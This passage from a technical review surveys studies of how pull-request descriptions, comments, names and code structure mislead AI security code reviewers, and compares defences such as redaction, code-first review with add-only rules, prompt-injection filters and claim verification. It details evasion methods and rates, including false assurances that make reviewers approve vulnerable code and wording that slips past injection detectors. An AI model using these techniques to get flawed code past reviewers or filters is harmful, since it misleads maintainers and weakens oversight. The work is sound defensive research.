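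With only the description removed, CodeRabbit still approved eight changes that it would have rejected without biasing text. Six of these approvals disappeared when either the commit message or the comments were also removed, so in those cases the two apparently swayed the reviewer only in combination. In one of the other two cases, the comments were enough by themselves, and in the other the commit message was. Alexopoulos and colleagues conclude that either channel can carry the bias for CodeRabbit, so a pipeline has to remove both. For Claude Code, removing either one along with the description was enough.

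That conclusion about CodeRabbit rests on only one case for each channel. Alexopoulos and colleagues also tested how stable the verdicts were by repeating the review ten times for every harmful change that had been rejected without biasing text. Claude Code approved 7 of 160 repeats (4%) and CodeRabbit 11 of 130 (8%). At CodeRabbit's rate, reviewing 13 such changes once would let about one through by chance, the same number that remained in each intermediate variant. Stripping every channel is still the sensible choice because it takes little more work than stripping two of the three, but the experiment is only weak evidence that it is necessary.

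All the pull requests in the table were harmful, so the results cannot show whether redaction also made the reviewers reject more good changes. No one had revised the code or the text to get past a reviewer that was already using redaction.

### The March version of the study

The March 2026 version had a different design, and people who quote its headline figure may overstate the effect of redaction. In *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review*, Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested 17 vulnerabilities from ten projects on Claude Code 2.1.15, which ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 unless a project had chosen another model. They allowed three revisions of the text and counted an unclear verdict as a failure. With the description removed, Claude Code caught 11 of the 16 vulnerabilities it had missed. When they also instructed it to ignore the commit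 metadata, it rejected 16 of the 17 changes, which is the 94% reported in the abstract.

In that last condition, the commit message and comments were still in the input, and some reviews still referred to them. The 94% therefore reflects redaction and instruction together. Only the later experiment, in October, shows that removal is sufficient, because it reached the same count for Claude Code, 16 of 17, after removing the text and without relying on the instruction.

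According to the March abstract, redaction and instructions also restored detection in every case that Copilot had missed. But for those 12 cases, which were reviewed through Copilot's chat with its GPT-4 option, the researchers only added an instruction to disregard the metadata. They did not retest the 22 changes that Copilot had initially rejected, so they could not tell whether the instruction made any of those verdicts worse.

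In the March version, the revisions changed only the description and left the commit message and comments as they were. The description may seem the most important channel partly because more effort went into it. If a submitter worked as hard on the comments, the channels might rank differently.

### What stripping leaves in the code

A submitter also chooses names, writes unused code and decides how to structure the program, all of which reaches the reviewer in the diff. In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) measured how much of this a sanitiser can remove. They inserted computer-optimised strings into 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions, in places where the strings would not affect the program's behaviour. The strings make no claims about safety, so the experiment measures how exposed each part of the code is, not how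 persuasive an ordinary assurance would be there.

Their sanitiser deleted comments and preprocessor directives, which are lines the compiler handles before it translates the rest of the program. Some directives define shorthand names called macros, and others switch blocks of code on or off. The table shows the evasion rates, in per cent, without the sanitiser for the three models they tested it on. All three date from 2024, and CodeAstra is a small model trained specifically to find vulnerabilities.

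| Place of the inserted string | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Llama 3.1 8B | CodeAstra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | 91.5 | 64.5 | 78.6 |
| Switched-off block | 98.8 | 99.0 | 42.6 |
| Macro name | 85.8 | 96.3 | 75.5 |
| Variable name | 26.9 | 34.7 | 4.7 |
| Unreachable code | 63.2 | 59.8 | 72.1 |

The sanitiser reduced the rates in the first three rows to zero and left the last two rows unchanged. The drop to zero is almost true by definition, since deleting the inserted string gives the model the original input. GPT-5-mini from August 2025, the newest model in the study, had lower evasion rates, at 10.6% for variable names and 17.6% for unreachable code.

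A stronger sanitiser could remove the unreachable code that Sun and colleagues used, because its condition is always false and an ordinary compiler would discard it. But no program can decide for every piece of code whether it will ever run. Deleting preprocessor directives is risky because they affect the compiled program. For instance, a directive might set the size of a buffer, and if a pull request introduced a vulnerability by changing that line, a reviewer that never saw the line would miss it. For a real review, it would be better to run the preprocessor with the project's own settings and show the model the result.

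### Stripping comments from honest code

Most pull requests are not attacks, so the sanitiser's effect on unaltered code matters at least as much as its effect on attacks. Comments appeared in 57.0% of the functions and preprocessor directives in 12.8%. Sun and colleagues ran the sanitiser on the 5,000 vulnerable functions without any inserted strings, and on 500 benign ones. The first two columns of figures below show rates in per cent before and after sanitising, and the last shows the difference in percentage points.

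| Model | Detection | False positives | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.4 → 23.6 | 11.0 → 9.6 | 11.4 → 14.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0 → 33.7 | 16.8 → 18.0 | 14.2 → 15.7 |
| CodeAstra | 69.1 → 69.1 | 70.0 → 63.4 | −0.9 → 5.7 |

Sun and colleagues count these shifts against sanitisation. Llama found 133 more vulnerabilities, an increase of 8.6%, when only text that does not execute was deleted, and they argue that such an unstable reviewer could just as well produce new errors. The instability is real, but the gap between detection and false positive rates widened for all three models, so on this test stripping did not harm their ability to tell vulnerable code from benign code, and may have helped a little. For Llama both rates rose, which looks mostly like the model flagging more code overall. CodeAstra kept its detection rate and raised 33 fewer false alarms.

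Two other models had only their false positive rates measured. GPT-4o's fell from 36.2% to 29.8%, while GPT-5-mini's rose from 54.4% to 56.2%, a difference of nine functions. These effects are small and come from tests on single functions, mostly with old models. They don't support the idea that stripping comments ruins a security review. Thornton's advice against stripping them doesn't support it either, because it rested on a four-point drop in one model.

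### Names and familiar patterns

Names are the hardest part of the submitter's writing to remove, because the code cannot do without them. A function's name can suggest that it cleans up dangerous input even when it does not. In *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025), some of the 22 models tested changed their verdicts after a simple renaming that would not have affected most static analysers. Misleading names can affect newer models too. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), a case study of Claude Opus 4.6, found that the model kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed deliberately obscured code. In *NameTrap* (2026), variable names steered coding agents towards insecure choices. A reminder to write secure code reduced the average success rate of this steering only from 22.3% to 19.2%, and increased the rate in 15 of 30 combinations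 of agent and model. These two 2026 studies concern tasks other than review, so they show that names still influence current models but not how often a name would change a reviewer's verdict.

Mitropoulos and colleagues suggest normalising names, which means replacing each one with a neutral label throughout the code. This would remove misleading names as reliably as stripping removes comments, but it would remove accurate names too. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* cites earlier research which found that misleading names harm a model's analysis more than random strings do, but also that removing meaningful names severely weakens its understanding of what code is for. Normalisation therefore seems likely to help a review when the submitter's names are misleading and to harm it when they are accurate.

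Sun and colleagues tested a weaker defence than replacing every name. They made five copies of each function, renamed up to two randomly chosen variables in each copy, and took the majority verdict. In a test with strings optimised against each model, evasion through variable names fell from 43.5% to 34.6% for Llama and from 85.4% to 82.7% for CodeAstra. The small benefit is unsurprising, since most copies of a function with many variables would still contain the harmful name. The result is therefore little evidence of how well replacing every name would work.

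After Llama was trained on altered functions labelled as vulnerable, evasion through comments fell from 42.0% to 0.2%, but evasion through variable names rose from 43.5% to 89.6%.

Even code with neutral names and no comments can mislead a model through its structure. Bernstein, Beste and colleagues (2025) showed in *Trust Me, I Know This Function* that models which recognise a common programming pattern tend to treat it as the usual version and overlook a small deviation. This happened with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0, and explicit warnings did not prevent it. The effect does not depend on surface cues such as variable names, so normalising them would not help. The paper's conference version (2026) reports that reasoning models are susceptible too.

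Redaction cannot prevent this, because the program itself is misleading. Running the code could reveal the deviation, but Bernstein and colleagues assumed a reviewer that only reads it.

### Filters that look for instructions

Many teams would rather keep the honest descriptions and remove only the dangerous ones. The available tools are mostly prompt injection filters, which look for commands to the model rather than misleading descriptions. The crudest filters search for known phrases. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) used a list of 3,963 phrases to search more than 1.2 billion web pages, and people then checked every match by hand. Such a list easily finds commands that tell a model to disregard its instructions, but it misses a sentence that describes a code change as routine, because that sentence contains nothing to match.

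Filters built on a language model can recognise new wording, but they use the same definition of the problem. The detector in *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) checks whether the text contains instructions that try to override or redirect the original task, and classes ordinary content as clean. A false assurance in a pull request contains no such instructions, so the detector is working correctly when it lets the assurance pass. *AgentWatcher* (2026) also examines the model's response, and treats an invalid answer or work on an additional task as a sign of injection. A reviewer that approves vulnerable code after reading a misleading description shows neither sign, because it has given a valid answer to the task it was set and done no other work.

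These filters have trouble detecting even real instructions when the wording sounds harmless. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) placed innocuously worded instructions inside longer documents and recorded the attack probability that three detectors assigned to them. The average was 0.070 for ProtectAI's detector, and 0.005 and 0.003 for the two sizes of Prompt Guard 2. The Prompt Guard scores depended on how harmful the injected instruction sounded, and hardly at all on whether it stood alone or inside a document.

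A stricter filter can also delete legitimate text. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) describes a filter that deleted steps from a recipe, probably because they were phrased as commands. The same filter let through a fraudulent payment request inside a bill, because the user had asked the assistant to pay that bill and the request fitted the task. A filter could easily make both mistakes in code review, because programmers conventionally write commit messages as commands ("Fix overflow in parser") and reviewers expect a pull request to include an argument that the change is safe.

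OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that once an attack relies on manipulation, detecting it is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. A filter that is given only the submitter's description lacks that context. If the submitter writes that the input has already been validated, the filter could assess the tone of the claim but would need the code to check whether it is true.

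## Judging the code before reading the text

Redaction also removes useful information in the description and comments. Code-first review is meant to keep that information by showing the model the text only after it has analysed the code alone. The text can still affect how the reviewer uses that analysis, so the design needs a rule about what the reviewer may change after reading it.

Forensic science has a similar procedure, called linear sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner needs the suspect's prints for comparison, but seeing them first can influence what the examiner sees in the mark from the crime scene. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that the examiner describes the mark before seeing the suspect's prints, and the procedure restricts later changes to that description. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory put more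 emphasis on a linear approach after it wrongly identified a man named Mayfield, partly because investigators found circular reasoning in that case.

Restricting later changes matters as much as the order. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners re-examined prints they had already judged, this time believing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. They changed 17% of their earlier judgements.

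### The procedure, step by step

1. A program strips the metadata and comments, as in the redaction pipeline above.
2. In the code-only call, the model receives the stripped diff and trusted files from the repository. It lists its findings, each with a location and a reason, and the program saves the list where no later call can edit it.
3. In the full call, a model receives the code, the saved findings and the submitter's text. It comments on the findings and may report new ones.
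4. The program combines the two results by a fixed rule and works out the verdict.

Ordinary software has to combine the results in the last step. If a model that has read the submitter's text combines them, the text can influence the verdict.

### Deleting findings or only adding them

Suppose a pull request removes a length check that ran before the program copied a message into a buffer. The code-only call records that a long message could now overrun the buffer. The full call, which also includes the description, then treats the check as redundant because the submitter described it that way.

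Under a deletion rule, the full call may withdraw findings. It withdraws this one, the list is now empty, and the program approves the change. Under an add-only rule, the full call may report new findings or attach notes to existing ones, but the program ignores any attempt to remove one. The finding stays, with a note that the submitter considers the check redundant, and the program withholds approval until somebody has looked into it. Which rule does better depends on whether the description is true:

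| Rule | Description is true | Description is false |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Correct approval | Vulnerable code approved |
| Add-only | False alarm | Vulnerability flagged |

If C is the set of findings from the code-only call and T the set from the full call, the add-only rule reports C ∪ T, every finding in either set. The submitter's text cannot remove anything in C, so it cannot push the detection rate below that of the code-only call. This guarantee comes from the design, as it does with redaction. A false assurance can still keep a finding out of T, but the review is then no worse than one with redaction.

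The add-only rule requires a second call, but it can catch flaws that redaction would miss, such as those GPT-5.5 caught in Melo and colleagues' benchmark because the description did not match the code. The full call can also add false alarms, and the rule gives up one of the main benefits of an honest description, explaining why suspicious-looking code is safe.

The rarer flaws are, the larger the share of rejections that fall on correct code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) estimates that if 10% of changes were defective, 34.7% of the rejections under its fullest review prompt would concern correct code. At 30%, the share would be 12.1%. With the same error rates and one defective change in a hundred, it would be about 85%. These error rates come from short, self-contained functions and cover defects in general, so they cannot predict how many false rejections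 a real project would see, but they show why a maintainer might want the deletion rule. The same study reviewed some correct programs twice, and 28 of 167 initial rejections became acceptances the second time. Because of this random variation, a deletion rule could clear some false alarms, but it could also lose real findings.

The full call might also keep a finding but lower its severity. If the project blocks pull requests only for severe findings, this has the same effect on the verdict as deleting the finding. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, describe a reviewer, PRGuard, that allows such downgrades. One call proposes vulnerabilities and a separate call checks each against the repository. A fixed rule then blocks the pull request if any vulnerability is confirmed, leaves a comment if the evidence for one is incomplete, and otherwise approves. PRGuard's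 model can read the comments in the diff from the start, so it is not a code-first reviewer.

With GPT-5.5, PRGuard's reviews identified the intended vulnerability in 54 of 63 harmful pull requests but blocked only 43, so at least 11 reviews described the flaw without blocking the change. With DeepSeek v4-pro, the figures were 52 and 49. PRGuard also blocked few safe changes, 5 of 50 with GPT-5.5 and 4 of 50 with DeepSeek. Chen and colleagues did not test how the submitter's text affected these results, so biasing text may not explain the missed blocks. But a project that merges everything PRGuard does not block would have merged those changes despite the identified flaws. An add-only rule therefore has to prevent findings from being downgraded as well as removed.

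### Four defences on four detectors

The most direct test of code-first review is the July 2026 study by Wu and Nita-Rotaru, which compared it with two kinds of instruction and with screening. They used 125 newly written C and C++ functions, each with a null-pointer dereference, an error in which the program follows a pointer that may not point to anything. The code compiled and passed any tests the project had, and GPT-5-mini confirmed the flaws.

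Two of the four detectors, OpenVul and VulnLLM-R, are small models trained to find vulnerabilities, based on Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B respectively. Vul-RAG uses GPT-4o-mini and retrieves similar past vulnerabilities for comparison. VulTrial uses GPT-4o in several roles. One agent proposes vulnerabilities, another defends the code and a board decides. The underlying models date from 2024 and 2025 and are far weaker than the leading models of December 2026.

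Another model wrote comments vouching for the code and revised them in response to the detector's answers. Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested these defences:

- **General instruction:** the prompt tells the detector to treat comments as untrusted and judge only the code.
- **Code-first instruction:** the detector must also reach a verdict from the code first and change it only if it finds a genuine mistake. The comments are in its input throughout.
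- **Separate code-only analysis:** the same rule applies, but the initial analysis comes from a separate call that sees the code without comments.
- **Screening:** another model removes every comment that it cannot verify from the visible code, before the detector runs.

The table gives evasion rates as percentages of the 105 to 115 flaws that each detector found without comments. A flaw counts towards the rate if any of ten kinds of comment made the detector miss it. The number before each arrow is for the initial comments and the number after it includes up to five rounds of revision.

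| Defence | OpenVul | VulnLLM-R | Vul-RAG | VulTrial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 → 97.4 | 62.8 → 91.2 | 43.2 → 95.5 | 100.0 → 100.0 |
| General instruction | 67.0 → 93.9 | 70.8 → 93.8 | 17.1 → 42.3 | 86.7 → 99.0 |
| Code-first instruction | 51.3 → 91.3 | 65.5 → 92.9 | 24.3 → 48.6 | 90.5 → 100.0 |
| Separate code-only analysis | 18.3 → 49.6 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 35.1 → 49.5 | 60.0 → 96.2 |
| Screening (existing comments only) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

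The code-first instruction and the separate analysis both have the model consider the code before the comments. The main difference is that the separate analysis leaves the comments out of the initial analysis. After revision, OpenVul's evasion rate was 91.3% with the instruction and 49.6% with the separate analysis, and VulnLLM-R's rates were 92.9% and 0%. For these two detectors, the instruction did little while the comments were still in the input, and most of the benefit came from removing them from the initial analysis.

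VulnLLM-R did not change a single verdict in up to 60 attempts per flaw (ten kinds of comment, each in its initial form and five revisions). An add-only rule would guarantee this result, but Wu and Nita-Rotaru used a deletion rule, and only the prompt limited when the detector could overturn the initial analysis. VulnLLM-R may have kept that analysis because it checked it and found it sound, or because it simply repeated the code-only call's conclusion. Tests on safe code could help distinguish these explanations, because a detector that only repeats the earlier verdict would also keep its false alarms, but the comparison of defences includes no false positive rates.

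A deletion rule may give little protection. VulTrial's evasion rate after revision fell only from 100% to 96.2%, because its later agents are supposed to challenge earlier conclusions. They read the misleading comments, treated the code-only analysis as mistaken and replaced it. Liu and Gao also found that an early verdict alone gave little protection. When a model judged the code first and then reconsidered in the same conversation, the gain under false assurances was only five percentage points.

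For Vul-RAG, the separate analysis worked no better than the instructions. Of 111 flaws, 55 evaded detection with the separate analysis, 47 with the general instruction and 54 with the code-first instruction. Vul-RAG searches for similar past vulnerabilities again after the code-only analysis, and the comments can affect what it finds. In half of the successful evasions without a defence, the comment had removed the past vulnerability that the original verdict relied on from the search results. Telling the model to distrust comments does not fix the search results, which may be why the instructions left nearly half of the flaws undetected even though they helped Vul-RAG so much. A code-first design should therefore keep the submitter's text out of both the prompt and the searches that support the code-only findings.

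Some of the remaining evasion may be due to chance. Without comments, VulTrial found 105 of the 125 flaws in the main experiment but 98 in another, which suggests that its verdicts vary from run to run. If a detector misses a flaw at random in 2% of attempts, it has about a 70% chance (1 − 0.98⁶⁰) of missing it at least once in 60 independent attempts. The rates after revision therefore overstate how often any one misleading comment would work.

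Screening has the lowest rates in the table, but they are not comparable with the others. Wu and Nita-Rotaru took the comments that had already succeeded against the undefended detectors, or the last version where none had succeeded, and measured how often these got past the screen. They did not revise the comments against the screen. The low rates therefore show that the screen recognised existing false claims, but not how well it would recognise claims written to get past it.

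No condition in this experiment used an add-only rule. The closest test is Thornton's double review, described above, which also left out safe code.

### Systems that keep untrusted text away from decisions

Designers of AI agents have a related problem with prompt injection, for instance when an assistant reads email from strangers. One response is the dual-model pattern. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to Simon Willison. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model's answers are stored in variables that the privileged model can pass on without seeing their contents.

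Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL in 2025. As Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the approach, a model turns the user's request into a computer program before the system reads any untrusted data. If the user asks the system to email today's schedule to their boss, the program reads the calendar, has a model without tools format the entries, and emails the result. Text hidden in a calendar entry can change what the email says but cannot add a step to the program.

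Information-flow control attaches labels to data and tracks them as the agent works. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Anything the agent derives from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy, which may, for example, forbid a bank transfer if untrusted text influenced the decision to make it. FIDES hides untrusted results in variables so they do not affect the label of everything that follows. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes both CaMeL and FIDES as implementations of the dual-model pattern. *Flowsh* (2026) applies information-flow control to the command line that an agent uses.

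On a benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent running GPT-4o, and none succeeded against FIDES with its policy checks on. But without attacks, FIDES completed 52.5% of the banking tasks, compared with 98.8% for the unprotected agent. FIDES failed many of these tasks by design, because they required the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file. Code review also depends on untrusted content, since the submitter's code is supposed to determine the verdict.

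### Which guarantees carry over to a code reviewer

The limits on actions carry over almost unchanged. A reviewer without the necessary tools cannot push code or send secrets to a stranger, however persuasive the pull request is. The submitter also cannot rewrite the review instructions if the system reads them from a trusted place. For example, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic's managed Code Review service has read-only access to the repository, does not build or run the code, and takes its instructions from the base or default branch, never from the pull request.

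Code review can also use a fixed sequence of steps. If ordinary software decides which model calls to make, the submitter's text cannot cancel the call that shows the model only the code. Using separate calls for each pull request can keep the text of one from affecting the review of another.

Separating the models does not protect the correctness of the judgement. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss an assistant that ranks job applicants, a close parallel to code review. If a separate model scores each résumé, a dishonest applicant cannot lower anyone else's score but can still raise their own. A submitter likewise needs to influence only the verdict on their own code. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, says that in the dual-model design an injection can "only corrupt an answer". That limit is useful for an assistant whose main danger is leaking data or taking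 harmful actions, but a reviewer's answer is the verdict. Dongol's proposed formal criterion also counts only data leaks, so a wrongly approved pull request would not violate it.

Restricting the format of the answer does not solve this either. FIDES can limit a quarantined model to answering yes or no. Costa and colleagues argue that a policy may then let the answer affect important actions, because untrusted text can influence only one bit of information. One bit is too little to carry new instructions to the agent, but it is enough to change a rejection into an approval.

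A stricter policy that based the verdict only on trusted data could never approve anything, because the submitter also wrote the code. The labels would have to distinguish the submitter's code, which may support an approval, from the submitter's text, which may not. Code-first review with an add-only rule in effect makes this distinction. The program approves only if the code-only call found nothing, so the text can turn an approval into a rejection but not the reverse. This limits the influence of the metadata and comments, but the code-only findings can still be wrong, and misleading names and program structure can still affect them.

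## Checking every safety claim against the code

Claim verification is meant to let a true description clear safe code, which an add-only rule does not allow. On this view, the submitter's text is dangerous only while the reviewer relies on untested statements, so once a statement has been confirmed against the code, it no longer matters who wrote it or why.

For pull requests, such a pipeline could work as follows:

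1. A model splits the submitter's text into separate claims about the code, for example that the calling function already limits the length of a message.
2. A separate call receives the code and the claims. It marks each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear, and quotes the line that decides the matter.
3. The reviewer receives the code and the checked claims, but not the original text.

The pipeline has to leave out the submitter's original text because much biasing text makes no claim about the code. Praise for the author, for example, can't be checked against the code, so the pipeline has to drop it, as redaction would. A submitter can also mislead with true claims. A description that correctly lists five checks may draw attention away from a sixth that is missing.

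### True and false notes about the same operations

Liu and Gao tested this approach on 916 pairs of vulnerable and fixed C/C++ functions, running 16,572 audits with eleven model configurations from four vendors. The claims to be checked came from a static analyser rather than a submitter. Liu and Gao wrote the analyser themselves so that they would know which of its notes were true.

For each sensitive operation in a function, such as an array access or a division, the analyser lists the conditions that hold on every path to it and any missing protection. In one pair, the vulnerable version did not check for a negative array index, and the fix added that check. A true note on the vulnerable version reported that the check was missing. The false assurance that replaced it placed the check on a line that contained only a return statement. To create false alarms, Liu and Gao took the fixed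 version and denied that one of its checks existed or gave any protection.

The model audited each function under some or all of six conditions: no notes, all the true notes, only true notes about operations the fix touched, only true notes about other operations, false assurances, and false alarms. The study mainly compares false notes with true notes about the same operations. Any note directs the model to a place in the code, so comparing false notes with no notes would mix that effect with the effect of the falsehood.

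Showing all the true notes raised accuracy by only two percentage points, which could be due to chance. The table shows the results, in per cent, when false notes replaced true ones in the first four configurations.

| Model | Vulnerable functions flagged: true notes → false assurances | Fixed functions cleared: true notes → false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75 → 64 | 67 → 79 |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87 → 90 | 37 → 55 |
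| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97 → 83 | 29 → 32 |
| qwen-plus (December 2025) | 88 → 87 | 31 → 39 |

False assurances made deepseek-chat miss vulnerabilities it had found when the notes were true. False alarms, contrary to their intent, led it to judge more of the fixed functions safe. Both changes were statistically significant, as was the rise from 37% to 55% for deepseek-flash. The 14-point drop for deepseek-v4-pro was not significant, but it was based on only 29 functions.

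### Why false assurances escape scrutiny

The models' answers suggest that assurances discourage them from inspecting the code. When a note reported a missing check, the model usually looked for it at that operation, found it and dismissed the note. But when a note reported that a check existed, the model more often repeated this as fact and moved on.

Liu and Gao measured this asymmetry with three quantities:

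- Assurance shift = share of vulnerable functions judged safe with false assurances − the same share with true notes.
- Alarm shift = share of fixed functions judged vulnerable with false alarms − the same share with true notes.
- Asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift.

The researchers defined the measure after seeing results from the first four configurations, then fixed their hypothesis before running the seven newer models. On average, false assurances moved these models' verdicts 11 points towards "safe", and false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". The mean asymmetry was 16 points (95% confidence interval 10 to 24). It was positive for every model except Kimi K2.6, which flagged most functions regardless of what was in the notes.

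Shahriar and colleagues interpret the effect of context as a change only in how readily a model flags code. If that were all the notes did, the two shifts should be about equal. Liu and Gao's result suggests that a claim the model can check against the code affects it differently from a general cue such as the author's standing.

False assurances may also be harder to refute, because a model has to establish that the code contains no such check, whereas it can refute a false alarm by finding one. To test this, Liu and Gao gave deepseek-chat the same claims in a separate call and asked it to verify each one. During ordinary audits, it had disputed a false assurance in 28% of its answers and a false alarm in 80%. When asked to verify the claims, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, which suggests that most of the problem was that it had not verified the assurances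 during the audits.

However, the jump from 28% to 76% overstates the improvement. The 28% is a share of answers, while the 76% is a share of individual claims, about three per function. The 28% also comes from a word-matching rule that missed roughly a quarter of the disputes. Two models that read a sample of DeepSeek answers estimated that 43% to 50% rejected a false assurance and 70% to 81% rejected a false alarm. The separate check also missed some false notes. Among 57 pairs that had both kinds, it refuted every false assurance for 36 functions and every false alarm for 48. At least one false assurance therefore survived in 21 of the 57, which may be all a submitter needs.

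### Moving the check into a separate call

Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the notes. The table shows how many percentage points each added to deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances, compared with presenting the notes plainly.

| Strategy | Set of pairs | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to quote the code before relying on a note | Study | +11 |
| Remove all assurances and keep the concerns | Study | None |
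| Print each cited source line beside the note | Study | None |
| Reword assurances as claims to verify | Study | +18 |
| The same rewording | Held-out | +8 |
| Check claims separately and withhold refuted ones | Development | +6 |
| Check claims separately and show refuted ones as contradicted | Development | +13 |
| The same check, showing refuted claims | Test | +12 |
| Reach a verdict first, then read the notes | Development | +5 |
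| Reach a verdict first, then read checked notes | Development | +6 |

The rewording was simple to apply, but its benefit was unclear on new code. With it, the reviewer caught 16 vulnerable functions it had previously missed in the 83-function study set, and missed one it had previously caught. This result remained highly significant after correction for the number of strategies tried. But Liu and Gao had used the same 83 functions to pick the best of four strategies and to measure its benefit. On 66 new functions, the reviewer gained ten detections and lost five, a difference that could easily be chance. Many prompt-based defences are chosen in the same way, usually without being tested on a second set of code.

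Printing the cited line also failed, even though the line contradicted the false note. The model did not use this evidence unless asked to check. Removing all assurances lowered detection by ten points when the notes were true, so true assurances had been useful.

After the failed replication, Liu and Gao developed further strategies on one set of pairs and reserved another set for a single test of the best one. That strategy used a separate call to check the claims against the code. The auditing model then received the confirmed claims, the unclear claims marked as unclear, and a list of the claims the code contradicted. Liu and Gao decided how to analyse the results before running the test on 300 unseen pairs, 141 of which had a vulnerable function suitable for false assurances.

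Detection by deepseek-chat rose from 54% to 66% (p = 0.002). It caught 23 vulnerable functions it had missed before and missed 6 it had caught. With true notes, its accuracy across vulnerable and fixed functions did not change, so the strategy had not just made the model flag more code. Detection by qwen-plus rose from 78% to 84%, with 15 functions gained and 7 lost, but the rise was not significant (p = 0.13). With true notes, its detection fell by five percentage points, which was also not significant.

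The gain for deepseek-chat may not carry over fully to pull requests. With verification, the model detected more of the vulnerabilities than the roughly 60% it detected with true notes and no verification. This is probably because every false assurance concerned an operation the fix had touched, so a list of contradicted claims pointed the model to the flaw. That would also explain why withholding those claims helped only half as much as showing them. A submitter who made false claims about other parts of the code, or none at all, would provide no such pointer.

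### The costs of verification

The separate check doubles the number of calls, although its answers are short. More seriously, the checker also rejects true concerns. It refuted 45% of those the analyser raised, confirmed 31% and left the rest unclear. It was much better at telling true assurances from false ones, refuting 76% of the false ones and only 2% of the true ones.

A pipeline should therefore use the check to remove assurances but not alarms. If the checker disputes an alarm, the alarm should stay in the report with the objection attached. This applies the add-only rule to claims.

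The check also needs a rule for unclear claims. Liu and Gao wrote false assurances that a model could refute by reading a single function, and most functions had at most 150 lines. A pull request may instead refer to another service, a test run or an earlier approval, as did the most effective appeals to outside evidence in Melo and colleagues' benchmark. A claim labelled "unclear" can still affect the verdict if the reviewer sees it. For security decisions, it is safer to treat an unclear assurance as if the submitter had never made it.

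### What it takes to confirm that code is safe

A quoted line of code is often too little to confirm a safety claim, because the evidence has to rule out every execution that triggers the fault. A single such execution is enough to show that the code is vulnerable.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a real bug in an Android driver that both a model-based filter and human reviewers had missed. The code rejects any value above 16 before using it as the limit of a loop that writes to a 16-element array. The check fails because the value is a 64-bit number that may be negative, and the program later shortens it to 32 bits. A suitable negative value passes the check and becomes 17, so the loop writes past the end of the array. Because the check looks sufficient in isolation, a model asked whether the code limits the value could quote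 the correct line and still be wrong.

Their system, EVIDENT, leaves this decision to a static analyser. EVIDENT takes a list of warnings from other tools and discards the false ones. For each warning, a model writes a small program, called a harness, that sets up the relevant part of the driver. The analyser then determines whether the error is possible for any input the harness allows. The model could still hide a bug by assuming, for example, that the input always lies between 0 and 16. EVIDENT therefore makes the harness cover the full range of each relevant number and checks that it includes the steps in the original warning. EVIDENT keeps the warning if a check fails or the analysis is inconclusive.

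Li and colleagues tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings, of which 40 were confirmed bugs. It discarded none of the bugs and 49% to 64% of the false alarms, depending on which of four models wrote the harnesses. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision instead, overall accuracy was 2.0 to 5.5 percentage points higher, but the model discarded 11 to 18 of the 40 bugs. This more dangerous method scores higher on accuracy because false alarms outnumber bugs four to one. EVIDENT's result on the 40 bugs is also compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 7%, and its harness checks do not prove that the harness preserves every relevant execution.

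Under this standard, many true assurances remain unconfirmed. EVIDENT kept at least 36% of the false alarms, and somebody still has to examine each one. Few projects could apply the standard to every sentence in a description, but it is reasonable for an assurance that would override a security finding.

### Correct verdicts with wrong reasons

The AI reviewer's own claims also need checking. In Alexopoulos and colleagues' experiment, when models flagged vulnerable files under neutral framing, they named the wrong problem in between 46% (Claude Opus 4.5) and 71% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of cases. A flag was therefore weak evidence that the model had found the vulnerability.

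The false alarms on fixed files had similar causes. Of the 181 that Alexopoulos and colleagues confirmed by hand, 40% involved overlooking a check in the same file and 39% involved a false statement about what the code does (a single alarm could have several causes). Checking the stated reason against the code could catch both kinds of error.

*Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that 30.3% of correct verdicts from ten models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to Grok-4, rested on wrong reasoning. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a function vulnerable but blamed a harmless line and praised the line that contained the flaw. A developer who followed that review would have repaired the wrong line. A submitter could also truthfully rebut the stated reason, and a reviewer that checked the rebuttal would then drop a correct finding.

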